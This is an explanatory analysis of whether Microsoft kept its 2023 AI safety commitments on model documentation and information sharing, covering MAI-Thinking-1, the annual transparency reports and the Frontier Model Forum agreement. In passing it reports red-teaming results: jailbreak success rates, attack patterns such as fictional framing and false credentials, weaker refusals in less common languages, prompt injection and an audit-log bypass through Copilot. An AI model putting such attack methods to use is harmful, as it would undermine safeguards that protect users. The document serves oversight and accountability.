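# Microsoft's 2023 AI safety policy on model reporting and information sharing: what it promised and what was done

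## What Microsoft published in October 2023 and what it committed to

In September 2023 the UK Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit. The UK government hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where governments, AI companies and researchers discussed the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Microsoft (2023) responded to the request on 26 October with *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a 24-page document (the "October 2023 policy" from here on). Its nine main sections correspond to the nine areas in the government's request. The third, "Model Reporting and Information Sharing", covers what Microsoft tells others about the AI models it builds or sells.

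The policy is voluntary, so checking whether Microsoft kept its commitments has to start from the policy's wording. The technology minister Paul Scully wrote in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that publication "formalises their own position on AI Safety to enable public scrutiny".

### The UK request

The government released its own list of possible practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the day after Microsoft published its answer, although it says it had worked with companies while drafting the list. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and called the list a potential menu for a very small number of companies.

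On the companion page that collects seven companies' answers, the UK Government says that reporting "increases government visibility into frontier AI development and deployment" and helps users decide whether and how to use an AI system. Microsoft wrote mostly about helping users make that decision.

Some of the reporting practices on the list concern the company as a whole. A developer would tell the authorities how it assesses and reduces risk and how its internal governance works, and update this information perhaps every 12 months. It would also report safety and security incidents, including near-misses, and give the dates, the models involved, the harm done and how it could have avoided the incident.

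Other practices apply to a single model at successive stages, from before training to deployment. Before training, the developer would send the government a high-level description of the model and its data, the maximum computing power it plans to use, and an argument that the training run is safe enough to start, with evidence from smaller models. During training, it would report evaluation results at each checkpoint, including any dangerous capabilities and whether it had expected them. At deployment, the government would receive a full account of the model, its risks and its safeguards. The public would receive a redacted version, such as a model card, which is a public document describing what a model does, how the developer tested it and its known risks.

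The amount of detail depends on the audience. Central government and security agencies would see complete information. Other developers would see less, mainly lessons about method, because details of particular models may be commercially sensitive. Outside auditors would get what they need case by case, customers would get the facts relevant to safe use, and the public would get a general version.

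The government admitted that nobody had yet settled which authority should receive this information, and it accepted that companies could share less as a result. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the Prime Minister announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the obvious British recipient, on 26 October, the same day as Microsoft's policy. That excuses some vagueness about whom to report to, but it is a weaker excuse for not specifying what to report.

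### The reporting section, passage by passage

Microsoft adopted transparency as one of its AI principles in 2019, and its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, specifies what its teams must communicate and to whom. Microsoft argues that the information people need depends on how they use AI. In its examples, someone using OpenAI's GPT-4 through Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, needs different information from a developer building GPT-4 into an application, and the same person has different needs when researching a medical procedure than when captioning holiday photos.

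Where Microsoft designs the whole product, it relies on the interface and supporting documents. It uses the Bing Chat interface to tell users that AI powers the system and to help them understand its limits. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an FAQ covering the functionality and security of the code it generates, and Bing Chat Enterprise also has an FAQ. In a single sentence on regulators, Microsoft writes that they may have broader questions, "best answered outside of the application in stand-alone documentation", and gives its Bing Chat white paper as an example.

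In the Azure OpenAI Service, by contrast, customers build their own systems with OpenAI's models, so Microsoft relies on documentation, chiefly Transparency Notes, which describe an AI service's purposes, capabilities and limits for customers. The note for Azure OpenAI covers the models' techniques, intended uses, limitations and potential biases. It builds on OpenAI's system cards, which are like model cards but cover a whole system.

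On sharing information with the public, Microsoft cites a September 2023 study of text-to-image models that it ran with OpenAI, and repeats its July promise to publish an annual report on how it governs AI.

The last paragraph covers Microsoft's exchanges with other organizations. In July 2023 Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body. Through it Microsoft had contributed to case studies on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures) and was helping to write guidance on "responsible disclosure" of vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Four pages later Microsoft describes this work as scoping a process for developers to receive and share such findings, which goes further than guidance. Microsoft had also contributed to draft guidance on safe model deployment from the Partnership on AI,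 a body that brings companies and civil society together. Its threat intelligence team, which tracks sophisticated attackers, exchanges information "with those best positioned to protect and use it". Microsoft doesn't name these recipients, who could include a government agency or only other firms' security teams.

### OpenAI's half of the answer

In 2023 Microsoft's frontier models came from OpenAI, and Microsoft wrote that the two companies' responses "should be read together". The reporting section of OpenAI (2023) adds nothing about reporting to governments. It discusses only system cards, which OpenAI had published for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 before July 2023 and for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision features after that.

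OpenAI gives more detail about how developers share information with each other. It says it started the Frontier Model Forum's working group on disclosure so that AI labs could confidentially warn one another about significant risks in frontier models. The group would begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, self-replication, deception and manipulation.

The two companies also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any model above a set capability threshold before either company deployed it. Microsoft says staff prepared detailed records for the board's reviews, showing how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. These records resemble those a developer would give the government at deployment under the UK list, but neither company offered to give them to the government.

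### Telling promises from descriptions

Most of the reporting section is in the present tense, so readers can easily think Microsoft promised more than it did. It helps to ask what Microsoft would have to do after October 2023 to make a sentence true, and whether an outsider could see that it had done it.

The sentence "Our Azure OpenAI Transparency Note provides context on text, image, and speech models" describes existing practice. A reader could confirm it on the day of publication, and Microsoft could have let the note become outdated a year later without contradicting the sentence.

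The "forthcoming, inaugural responsible AI transparency report", by contrast, is a promise with a checkable result. Microsoft says the report will cover how its governance systems work and develop, and will include case studies. Either a report with that content appears or it doesn't. (It did, and the series has reached Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).)

The section on capability scaling includes a statement of support that depends on others acting first: "Microsoft also supports the formation of a globally coordinated licensing regime". In July, Microsoft had said that such a regime should require developers to give advance notice of large training runs. It was therefore endorsing a law that would oblige it to give notice, but it did not undertake to give notice while no such law existed.

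The sentence about responsible disclosure is harder to classify because "We are collaborating" describes work under way, without giving a date or specifying what the work will produce. It is probably best read as a weak promise that some guidance will result.

### What Microsoft offered governments

Microsoft's reporting section mentions regulators only as readers of stand-alone documents such as the Bing Chat white paper. It does not commit Microsoft to giving governments access to its models, notifying them of training runs or reporting incidents to them. The UK list had suggested that governments receive both incident reports and details of a model before its training starts. The list treated access to models separately, as something for independent outside evaluators.

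In a rapid review published by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 researchers scored six companies' policies against the 42 practices on the UK list, giving two points for each practice a company clearly met and one for a "maybe". Microsoft got 75%, level with Google DeepMind, behind Anthropic's 82% and just ahead of OpenAI's 74%. None of the six did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities. The review covered only what the companies had written, so the scores don't measure their conduct.

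Nate Soares and Matthew Gray were harsher in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), written for MIRI, a research institute that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. Both ranked Microsoft fourth of six companies. Gray wrongly says that Microsoft never mentions biological risks; Microsoft lists biosecurity among the topics for outside red-team tests of models it might train itself. Gray argues more convincingly that, in general, policies like these give a reader little to evaluate without the company's track record.

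### The July 2023 commitments

The October 2023 policy relies on promises that Microsoft had made three months earlier. A graphic at the top of each section links that section to those promises. Plain-text copies, such as the one in the AGORA archive, omit the graphics, so readers need the original PDF to trace the links. Some of the same information is in the blog post *Progress with our AI commitments*, where Microsoft counts the FMF and Partnership on AI work towards the White House commitments on information sharing and evaluation standards.

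Microsoft made two sets of promises. One was the list of eight in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), all of which Microsoft endorsed in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*. The second item on the list comes closest to a promise about governments. It commits companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Its concrete requirement is to establish or join a forum, and companies are to engage with governments "as appropriate". The sixth item requires a public report, with safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, for each significant new model release. It covers only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model available in July 2023, so it would not apply to a weaker model of Microsoft's own.

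The other set was Microsoft's own 14 commitments, which Microsoft (2023) listed in a document dated 19 July (the October footnotes link to a version of 21 July). Four of them supply much of what the reporting section lacks.

Commitment 1 is about red teaming. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft would refer customers to the results OpenAI makes available. For "new and highly capable" foundation models that it trained itself, Microsoft would bring in independent experts before release to test for dangerous capabilities, and would share summaries with "key stakeholders". Microsoft never says who these stakeholders are, though they might include a government.

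Microsoft's commitment 7 is to join an "approved multistakeholder exchange of information" about critical threats to highly capable models. In the explanation underneath, Microsoft describes timely exchange between the private and public sectors, so the commitment involves governments. But it says only that it is "supportive of exploring appropriate models" for such an exchange, and it doesn't say who would approve it. The headline also refers to threats *to* models, such as theft, rather than the dangers a model might itself create.

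Commitment 10 has the firmest wording. In it, Microsoft promises to produce documentation similar to OpenAI's system cards for the foundation models it trains, covering capabilities, limitations, behaviour, intended and unsupported uses, and summarised red-teaming results. The commitment does not include the words "highly capable", so on a plain reading it also applies to small models.

Commitment 13 is the annual report, which Microsoft later described as a step beyond the White House commitments.

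Two other commitments are related to model reporting and information sharing. In commitment 5, Microsoft said it would write a safety plan before training any highly capable model, much as the UK list suggests, but it did not offer to show the plan to anyone. In commitment 2, it said it would update the White House at the end of 2023 on progress on evaluation standards, but not on any model.

Vague terms such as "key stakeholders" are a common problem in voluntary pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the White House wording often leaves unclear what a company must do to satisfy a commitment, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the results. Microsoft also didn't include tests for whether it had kept its promises. The tests in the last column below are an interpretation of its wording, strict where the wording is specific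 and lenient where it is vague.

| Promise | Source | Audience | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the OpenAI models it offers through Azure | Microsoft, July 2023, no. 10; described as existing practice in October | Customers | An up-to-date Transparency Note that draws on OpenAI's system cards |
| Document the foundation models it trains itself | Microsoft, July 2023, no. 10 | Customers and other users | A document for each released model, with limits, uses and a red-team summary |
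| Have outside experts test its new, highly capable models before release, and share summaries | Microsoft, July 2023, no. 1 | "Key stakeholders" | Evidence of independent testing before release, and a summary that someone outside Microsoft has received |
| Publish an annual report on AI governance | Microsoft, July 2023, no. 13; repeated in the reporting section | The public | A report every year, covering governance systems and case studies |
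| Report publicly on significant new models above the 2023 frontier | White House, no. 6 | The public | A report for each such release, with safety evaluations and adversarial test results |
| Help develop "responsible disclosure" through the FMF | Microsoft, October 2023, reporting section | Other developers | Finished guidance or a working process, with Microsoft taking part |
| Join a forum and work toward sharing information on risks | White House, no. 2 | Other developers and governments | Membership of a forum, plus some sign that risk information reaches governments |
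| Join an exchange on threats to highly capable models | Microsoft, July 2023, no. 7 | Companies and the public sector | Membership of a working exchange that includes public bodies |

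## Documentation for customers and the public

### Transparency Notes and the new cards

Microsoft said in July 2023 that its Transparency Notes describe what an AI service can and can't do, and give customers advice on improving performance and building the technology into their own systems. A single note covers all of OpenAI's models on the Azure OpenAI service, and it is closer to a user manual than to a test report.

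In July 2023 Microsoft had notes for the Azure OpenAI Service and for 14 Cognitive Services, its ready-made tools for tasks such as recognising speech. Its 2024 transparency report gave a total of 33, and the 2025 report gave 40. Part of the first increase may come from a change in what Microsoft counted, because the July 2023 figure covers only those two product lines.

These totals are a poor guide to whether Microsoft updated the notes as it added new models. One note covers all the OpenAI models on Azure, so the count would be the same whether Microsoft revised that note for every new model or left it unchanged for two years. To check, a customer has to compare the note's revision date with the date each model joined the service.

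In 2026 Microsoft began using a different format. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes separate templates for models, platform services that customers build on, and finished applications such as Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Between January and the report's publication, Microsoft issued 20 application and platform cards. They cover behaviour, capabilities, limitations, safety components and governance, and list what customers should do. Separate templates should help customers see whether a warning concerns the underlying model or the product around it. The change also makes progress harder to track, because readers cannot usefully compare 20 cards with 40 notes.

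Microsoft says it redesigned its model cards and data summaries partly to satisfy a California law on training data and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its other reasons include customer interest and outside research.

### MAI-Thinking-1 against the July 2023 list

MAI-Thinking-1 is the best test of Microsoft's promise to document the models it trains itself. Microsoft AI, the company's in-house model division, trained this reasoning model from scratch. Selected customers got a private preview on 2 June 2026, and a public preview was open by 12 August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

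Most of the documentation is in three sources. The longest is the technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), at more than 100 pages. The others are a short launch card, Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, and an entry in the catalogue where developers choose models, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

| What Microsoft promised | Where it appears | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Launch card and technical report | Yes |
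| Limitations | Technical report, with more in the catalogue entry | Yes, but scattered |
| System behaviour | Technical report | Yes |
| Intended uses | Launch card | Yes |
| Unsupported uses | Catalogue entry, by 13 August; absent from the launch card | Yes, but apparently late |
| Summary of red-team results | Technical report | Yes |
| Outside testing before release, including dangerous capabilities | Technical report: unnamed vendors, no structured dangerous-capability tests | Partly |

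The launch card is the weakest of these documents. Six of its fields, including supported languages, output formats and the acceptable use policy, contain only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information", where the provider is Microsoft. Five more fields refer the reader to the technical report.

That report is much better, and more candid than the launch post. In the post, Microsoft AI wrote that human raters preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The technical report shows that the margin was narrow, with MAI-Thinking-1 winning 49% of comparisons and losing 45%. It also shows that raters preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%, which the post omitted.

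The technical report also describes some specific weaknesses. Testers found that in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay, the model would produce harmful content that it reliably refused to produce in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages and closed much of the gap, but still lists less common languages as a problem.

It also reports results on about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model past its safeguards. Simple one-step tricks worked 4.4% of the time, compared with 26.8% for adaptive attacks, which search for a working prompt or build up over several turns. The Claude and GPT models in the comparison had broadly similar rates, although their results include the providers' own safety filters.

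The red-team summary covers 15 rounds of internal testing and more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 turns. Six attack patterns recurred, including fictional framing and false claims to professional credentials. Microsoft AI reports that its fixes cut successful attacks by roughly 22% across the top-priority categories, with drops of about 44% for jailbreaks and 20% for attacks involving mental health. It gives no starting rates with these figures, so readers can't tell how often the attacks still succeed.

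The internal testers worked mainly in English and did not test how the model behaves when it uses tools as an agent. This is a serious omission, because Microsoft sells the model for agentic coding, and its 2026 transparency report lists agentic risks among the main ones for this model. Microsoft does warn customers in the catalogue entry that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls. It also rules out using the model as the sole basis for decisions on matters such as medical care, credit or employment.

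The June card has no section for these warnings, though early customers needed them as much as later ones did. The August entry is also incomplete. It rules out languages other than those "listed in §2.5" but has no §2.5. The text probably comes from a longer card.

### Testing by outsiders

Commitment 1 also called for outside experts to test any "new and highly capable" Microsoft model before release, including for dangerous capabilities.

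Microsoft AI reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team and third-party vendors each tested MAI-Thinking-1. The AI Red Team is independent of the model's developers but part of Microsoft, so only the vendors count towards this promise. Microsoft AI doesn't name the vendors or separate their findings from the AI Red Team's. The testing exposed a weakness to an automated attack that keeps refining a prompt until it works, and the developers built new training data to fix that weakness.

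The dangerous-capability part is missing. Microsoft AI lists "structured dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations" as out of scope for the release. These evaluations measure how much a model could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon.

Microsoft tested whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model compared well with Sonnet 4.6 in that category. But a refusal test doesn't measure how much useful help the model can give once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. That matters because about a quarter of the adaptive jailbreaks did so across all subjects.

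On the most natural reading, Microsoft kept its promise to bring in outsiders but not its promise about what the testing would cover. Microsoft could reply that MAI-Thinking-1 is not "highly capable", a term its commitments do not define precisely, and could point out that raters preferred Opus 4.6. That defence is hard to reconcile with the launch post, where Microsoft AI calls the model "toe-to-toe with Claude Opus 4.6" on a software engineering benchmark. The model is also far stronger than GPT-4, the leading model when Microsoft made its commitments.

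### Microsoft's other models

Eight weeks after launching MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft published a much fuller model card for a smaller model, designed to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The card, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), dated 27 July, lists out-of-scope uses and known limitations and describes the red-teaming, all in one place.

The AI Red Team also used an environment cut off from the internet to measure how well the model could write malware and develop exploits. It then ran automated attacks that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Finally, an outside party did its own assessment and found nothing of critical severity. Microsoft AI doesn't name the assessor or describe any less serious findings.

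Only approved customers can use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and only inside one Microsoft security product, yet its model card is better than that of the more widely available model. Microsoft may have tested cyber capabilities here because they are an obvious danger in a cybersecurity model, but the card shows that the company knows how to produce what it promised in 2023.

MAI-Image-1, an image generator from autumn 2025, is an earlier example. Microsoft reports that it was among the first companies to publish both a model card and a data summary under the EU code. A case study in the 2026 transparency report describes the testing. The team began with the raw model, which could produce some harmful images, then turned on filters for prompts and outputs and tested the filtered model on internal and public test sets.

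In a last check on child safety, the team found that the model sometimes drew children when the prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. Microsoft's account is useful for showing how the developers made a decision, but it describes the remaining problems as a "small subset" or "highly ambiguous" and gives no failure rates.

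It is unclear what documentation, if any, Microsoft published for MAI-1-preview, a text model it opened to public testing in August 2025. Commitment 10 makes no exception for previews, so releasing the model without documentation would have broken that commitment.

### Training data and publication dates

Commitment 10 doesn't mention training data, so Microsoft's data summaries go beyond what it promised in 2023. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) discloses that Microsoft used conversation logs from consumer Copilot users who had not opted out, after filtering out identifying information. It lists public sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It does not name the private datasets Microsoft acquired from third parties, because those deals are confidential. Such confidentiality is normal commercial practice, but it fits poorly with the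 launch post's claim that "we don't rely on opaque data".

The summary is dated 12 August 2026, ten weeks after the model's first release, and gives the same date for the model's entry into the EU market. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which covers a smaller coding model, gives 2 June as the date of the release, the EU launch and the summary itself. Since both summaries are dated the day their model reached the EU, European rules probably set the timetable, although MAI-Thinking-1's move from private to public preview could also explain the date of its summary.

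In the MAI-Thinking-1 summary, Microsoft AI states that it collected some of the training datasets as late as July 2026, although it released the model on 2 June. Either one of the dates is wrong, or Microsoft trained the model further before the August preview, in which case the red-team results from June are for an earlier version.

### The annual report

Microsoft published its Responsible AI Transparency Reports in May 2024, in June 2025 and on 1 September 2026. The gaps were about 13 and 14 months, but Microsoft has still published one report per calendar year since the promise, which is enough to count as annual.

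As promised, all three editions also explain how Microsoft governs AI and include case studies. The 2026 edition's account of governance focuses on a rewrite of the Responsible AI Standard, which now has separate chapters for developing and deploying AI. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in particular cases, such as agents or frontier models. The report also explains who is responsible. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a council that holds quarterly oversight meetings.

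Commitment 13 also promised information on Microsoft's "performance in managing AI responsibly and safely", and the report is weaker on this point. Its most prominent figure is a count of nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft also counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", meaning systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights.

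These figures show that a review process exists and that staff use it often. They don't show how many products the reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for changes, or how many caused problems after passing, so a count of 2,500 could come from a strict process or from one that approves nearly everything. It is also unclear what Microsoft counted, because it writes in one place that it "assessed" nearly 2,500 releases and in another that teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases "to receive guidance". The depth of review varies too, since employees answer a short set of factual questions and a system then assigns the requirements for their product.

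Case studies could fill this gap, but Microsoft chooses which ones to publish. The detailed case studies on Copilot Cowork, Copilot Health (a service for health questions) and Microsoft's image models all end with a release. An account of a product that reviewers stopped would be better evidence of whether the process constrains what Microsoft releases.

The report does include one incident that is awkward for Microsoft. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. The annual report would be a better record of performance if it included more incidents like this.

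### Independent scores

Outside researchers have scored Microsoft's disclosure at least twice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight White House commitments. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

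Microsoft scored 73.3% (22 of 30 points), which put it fourth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and well above the average of 53%. It missed the point for red-teaming every risk area in the White House text, which only OpenAI and Anthropic earned. The score measures disclosure, so Microsoft could have lost points for work it did but never described. Because of its cut-off date, the study covers none of the MAI models discussed here.

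Academic researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on much more detailed disclosures. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, the model itself, and its use after release. In 2024 Microsoft scored 62 for Phi-2, a small language model, against an average of 58. Companies submitted their own reports that year, so Microsoft could make its case. But Phi-2 was a minor part of its business, so the score reveals little about the products most of its customers use.

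Microsoft is not among the 13 companies in the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, changed many of the indicators and found that the average score had fallen to about 40. IBM, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, so commercial secrecy doesn't prevent a company like Microsoft from disclosing more. One of the new indicators is whether a developer names the parties it hired to evaluate a model's risks. MAI-Thinking-1 would not meet it, judging by the model's June technical report.

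## Sharing information with other AI developers

Model cards are public, but what Microsoft tells Google or Anthropic about a dangerous flaw is mostly private, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies and the FMF choose to publish. Those publications show that the channel Microsoft described in October 2023 now exists and that Microsoft has joined it, but not whether Microsoft has ever sent a warning through it.

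### From "responsible disclosure" to a signed agreement

On 25 October 2023, the day before Microsoft published its policy, the FMF's four founders announced that they were developing a "responsible disclosure process". According to their joint text in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), AI labs would use it to share warnings about problems and ways to fix them. Some members had already made discoveries relevant to national security, and the founders thought this work could serve as a case study.

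The FMF then said little about the process for over a year. Its new executive director, Chris Meserole, set out plans for 2024 in the FMF's *Year in Review* (2023) that included research grants, an advisory board, white papers and new members, but not the disclosure process.

In March 2025, 17 months after the announcement, every FMF member signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. The Forum explains in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had spent the past year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections. It doesn't say outright that this is the process promised in 2023, but the subject matter is nearly identical and Meserole calls responsible disclosure "core to our mission" in the same text, so it is reasonable to treat the agreement as the result.

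Microsoft is a party to the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists it among the six companies in the pilot, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Chris Meserole also told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that all Forum members had joined the agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Microsoft had promised to help develop either guidance or a process. A process now exists and Microsoft takes part in it, which keeps the promise on a lenient reading.

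### What members can share, and for what purpose

Members can tell each other about flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. They can also share who is trying to break into or manipulate the models, and how, and report "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and model autonomy as examples of these capabilities.

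This is slightly broader than the 2023 plan, which didn't mention threats from attackers. But OpenAI had wanted the FMF's working group to start with a list that included deception and manipulation, and the agreement's examples include neither.

Only member firms can receive the information. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this in May.

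The agreement also restricts what recipients do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including testing models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and generating training data to close a known safety gap. If Google warned Microsoft that a Google model had become unexpectedly good at hacking, Microsoft could test its own models for the same ability, but it couldn't use the warning to build a better commercial coding model. The rule is hard to enforce because researchers can't forget what they have learned about a rival's model, and the Forum doesn't explain how it would detect a breach.

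### How a finding would reach another company

The FMF has described the agreement's rules and purpose but not how to submit information, so the steps below are a reconstruction. Suppose Microsoft's AI Red Team finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, and suspects it would also work on other companies' models.

1. Microsoft checks that the finding is within the agreement's scope. This one clearly is. A model's habit of inventing legal citations probably isn't, however much it matters to customers, because the agreement is about national security and public safety.
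2. Microsoft decides whether to share it. Nothing in the agreement's public description obliges it to, and it could fix its own models first.
3. Microsoft sends the details, perhaps including the prompts themselves, through the FMF's confidential channel.
4. The details reach people at the other companies who work on that risk. In its early trials, the FMF helped notify researchers' counterparts at other firms.
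5. The recipients try the jailbreak on their own models and fix any that fail.

The FMF hasn't said publicly whether every member gets every finding, how soon a company should share one, or whether recipients must report back. If recipients don't report back, Microsoft might never learn whether its warning helped anyone.

Microsoft's process for ordinary software flaws is much better specified. Microsoft says in its October 2023 policy that the Microsoft Security Response Center receives reports from outside researchers, confirms the flaw, and works with the researcher and the product team on a fix. The center then publishes information about the flaw and credits the finder. In its July 2023 commitments, Microsoft said it would also follow coordinated disclosure for flaws in its supply chain, and would not publish details that could put customers or competitors "in imminent danger". Coordinated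 disclosure delays publication until there is a fix, so outsiders can eventually inspect the result, but the FMF has announced no equivalent plan to publish at the end of its process.

### Competition law

Private talks between competitors can raise antitrust problems even when the subject is safety, because companies could use them to coordinate products or release dates. In 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggested that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease this concern. (GovAI is a research centre on AI governance.)

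It evidently didn't settle the matter. The FMF needed a year of work with lawyers before its members signed, and it says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. But Meserole told Congress in 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export control law.

Meserole said more guidance would be especially valuable on adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is "adversarial" when the developer does this at industrial scale and against the provider's terms. This is a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and a commercial problem because the copy competes with the original.

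The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes cooperation between leading AI companies on model copying and gives the FMF agreement as background. A competition authority would have good reason to scrutinize this cooperation because it protects the companies' revenue as well as the public.

### Has Microsoft used the channel?

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that its members "have successfully shared" information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. In May, it added that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms. Neither update gives the number of exchanges, names a sender or recipient, or describes a particular flaw that a company had fixed. There appears to be no public count of these exchanges.

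The FMF has named two examples of information sharing, both from the trials before the agreement. It briefed members on Anthropic's jailbreak findings and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. Both companies had already published the material themselves, so the examples are weak evidence of a confidential exchange. Neither came from Microsoft. The reported cooperation against model copying may be a more recent case, but it is not evidence that Microsoft contributed a finding.

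In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft writes that "FMF members have leveraged" the agreement to advance shared knowledge about reducing risks. This could mean that Microsoft, which is a member, has used the agreement heavily or not at all. The wording may be vague because of confidentiality. Or Microsoft may mostly receive information, since for most of this period its frontier models came from OpenAI. But its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, so it has probably found things that other developers would want to know.

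There is better evidence that Microsoft has shared attack information publicly. It ran a contest on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email. More than 800 participants submitted over 200,000 attack prompts against a simulated email assistant, and the organisers compiled them into a public dataset that any developer can use to test or train defences. The dataset doesn't replace confidential warnings about risks such as biological weapons, but outsiders can confirm that it exists and judge how useful it is.

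The same gap between joining and using an exchange affects commitment 7, Microsoft's promise to join an "approved multistakeholder exchange" on threats to models. The FMF agreement covers such threats, but its six members are all AI developers, a single kind of stakeholder, and the FMF doesn't mention any outside body that approved the arrangement. Microsoft has met the company-to-company part of this commitment by joining, but an exchange limited to AI developers can't satisfy all of it.

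### Confidentiality and outside checks

Developers have good reasons to keep the content they share secret. A collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a detailed account of how a model helps with biological weapons could be dangerous even after the developer fixes that model, because other models may have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies will stop sharing if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing ground to competitors.

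For the same reason, it advises against rules that would require a company to report a finding to a regulator once it has shared that finding with peers. Without such rules, companies are probably more candid with each other, but six companies could know about a serious danger before any government does.

The main objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the exchange works. The FMF's public statements would fit six companies exchanging urgent warnings every week, but they would also fit companies that shared only a few files in the first year. Outsiders also can't see whether a member takes information without contributing any. A voluntary system is vulnerable to this because a company benefits from other members' warnings whether or not it sends its own.

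Confidentiality justifies withholding the jailbreaks, but it is a poor reason to withhold all the numbers. The FMF could publish yearly totals for each category, the number of members that contributed, and how often a warning led to a fix. Microsoft already publishes a comparable figure for security, reporting that it processed more than 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center in 2025.

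Meserole advised Congress to focus on "signal rather than volume", and a high count could indeed consist of trivial reports. In a group of six companies, readers might sometimes be able to guess from the totals alone which one had a problem. Yearly figures would reduce that risk, and a count of fixes would measure quality better than a count of messages.

A different industry body may eventually provide more of a check. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early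 2027, without government oversight. The three companies founded the FMF with Microsoft, which is not named among those planning the new body.

### Published guidance

The FMF's publications are easier to check than the information its members exchange privately, although Microsoft's share of the work is often unclear. The first publication, in October 2023, was the set of red-teaming case studies that Microsoft contributed to. The founders also agreed on a common definition of red teaming, according to the FMF's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. A shared definition helps companies compare results, but it doesn't commit them to a minimum amount of testing.

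Later guidance is more technical. In February and March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published briefs on setting thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and on how much detail to report from biological safety evaluations. The May 2026 brief distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, and from incident response, which means containing the damage.

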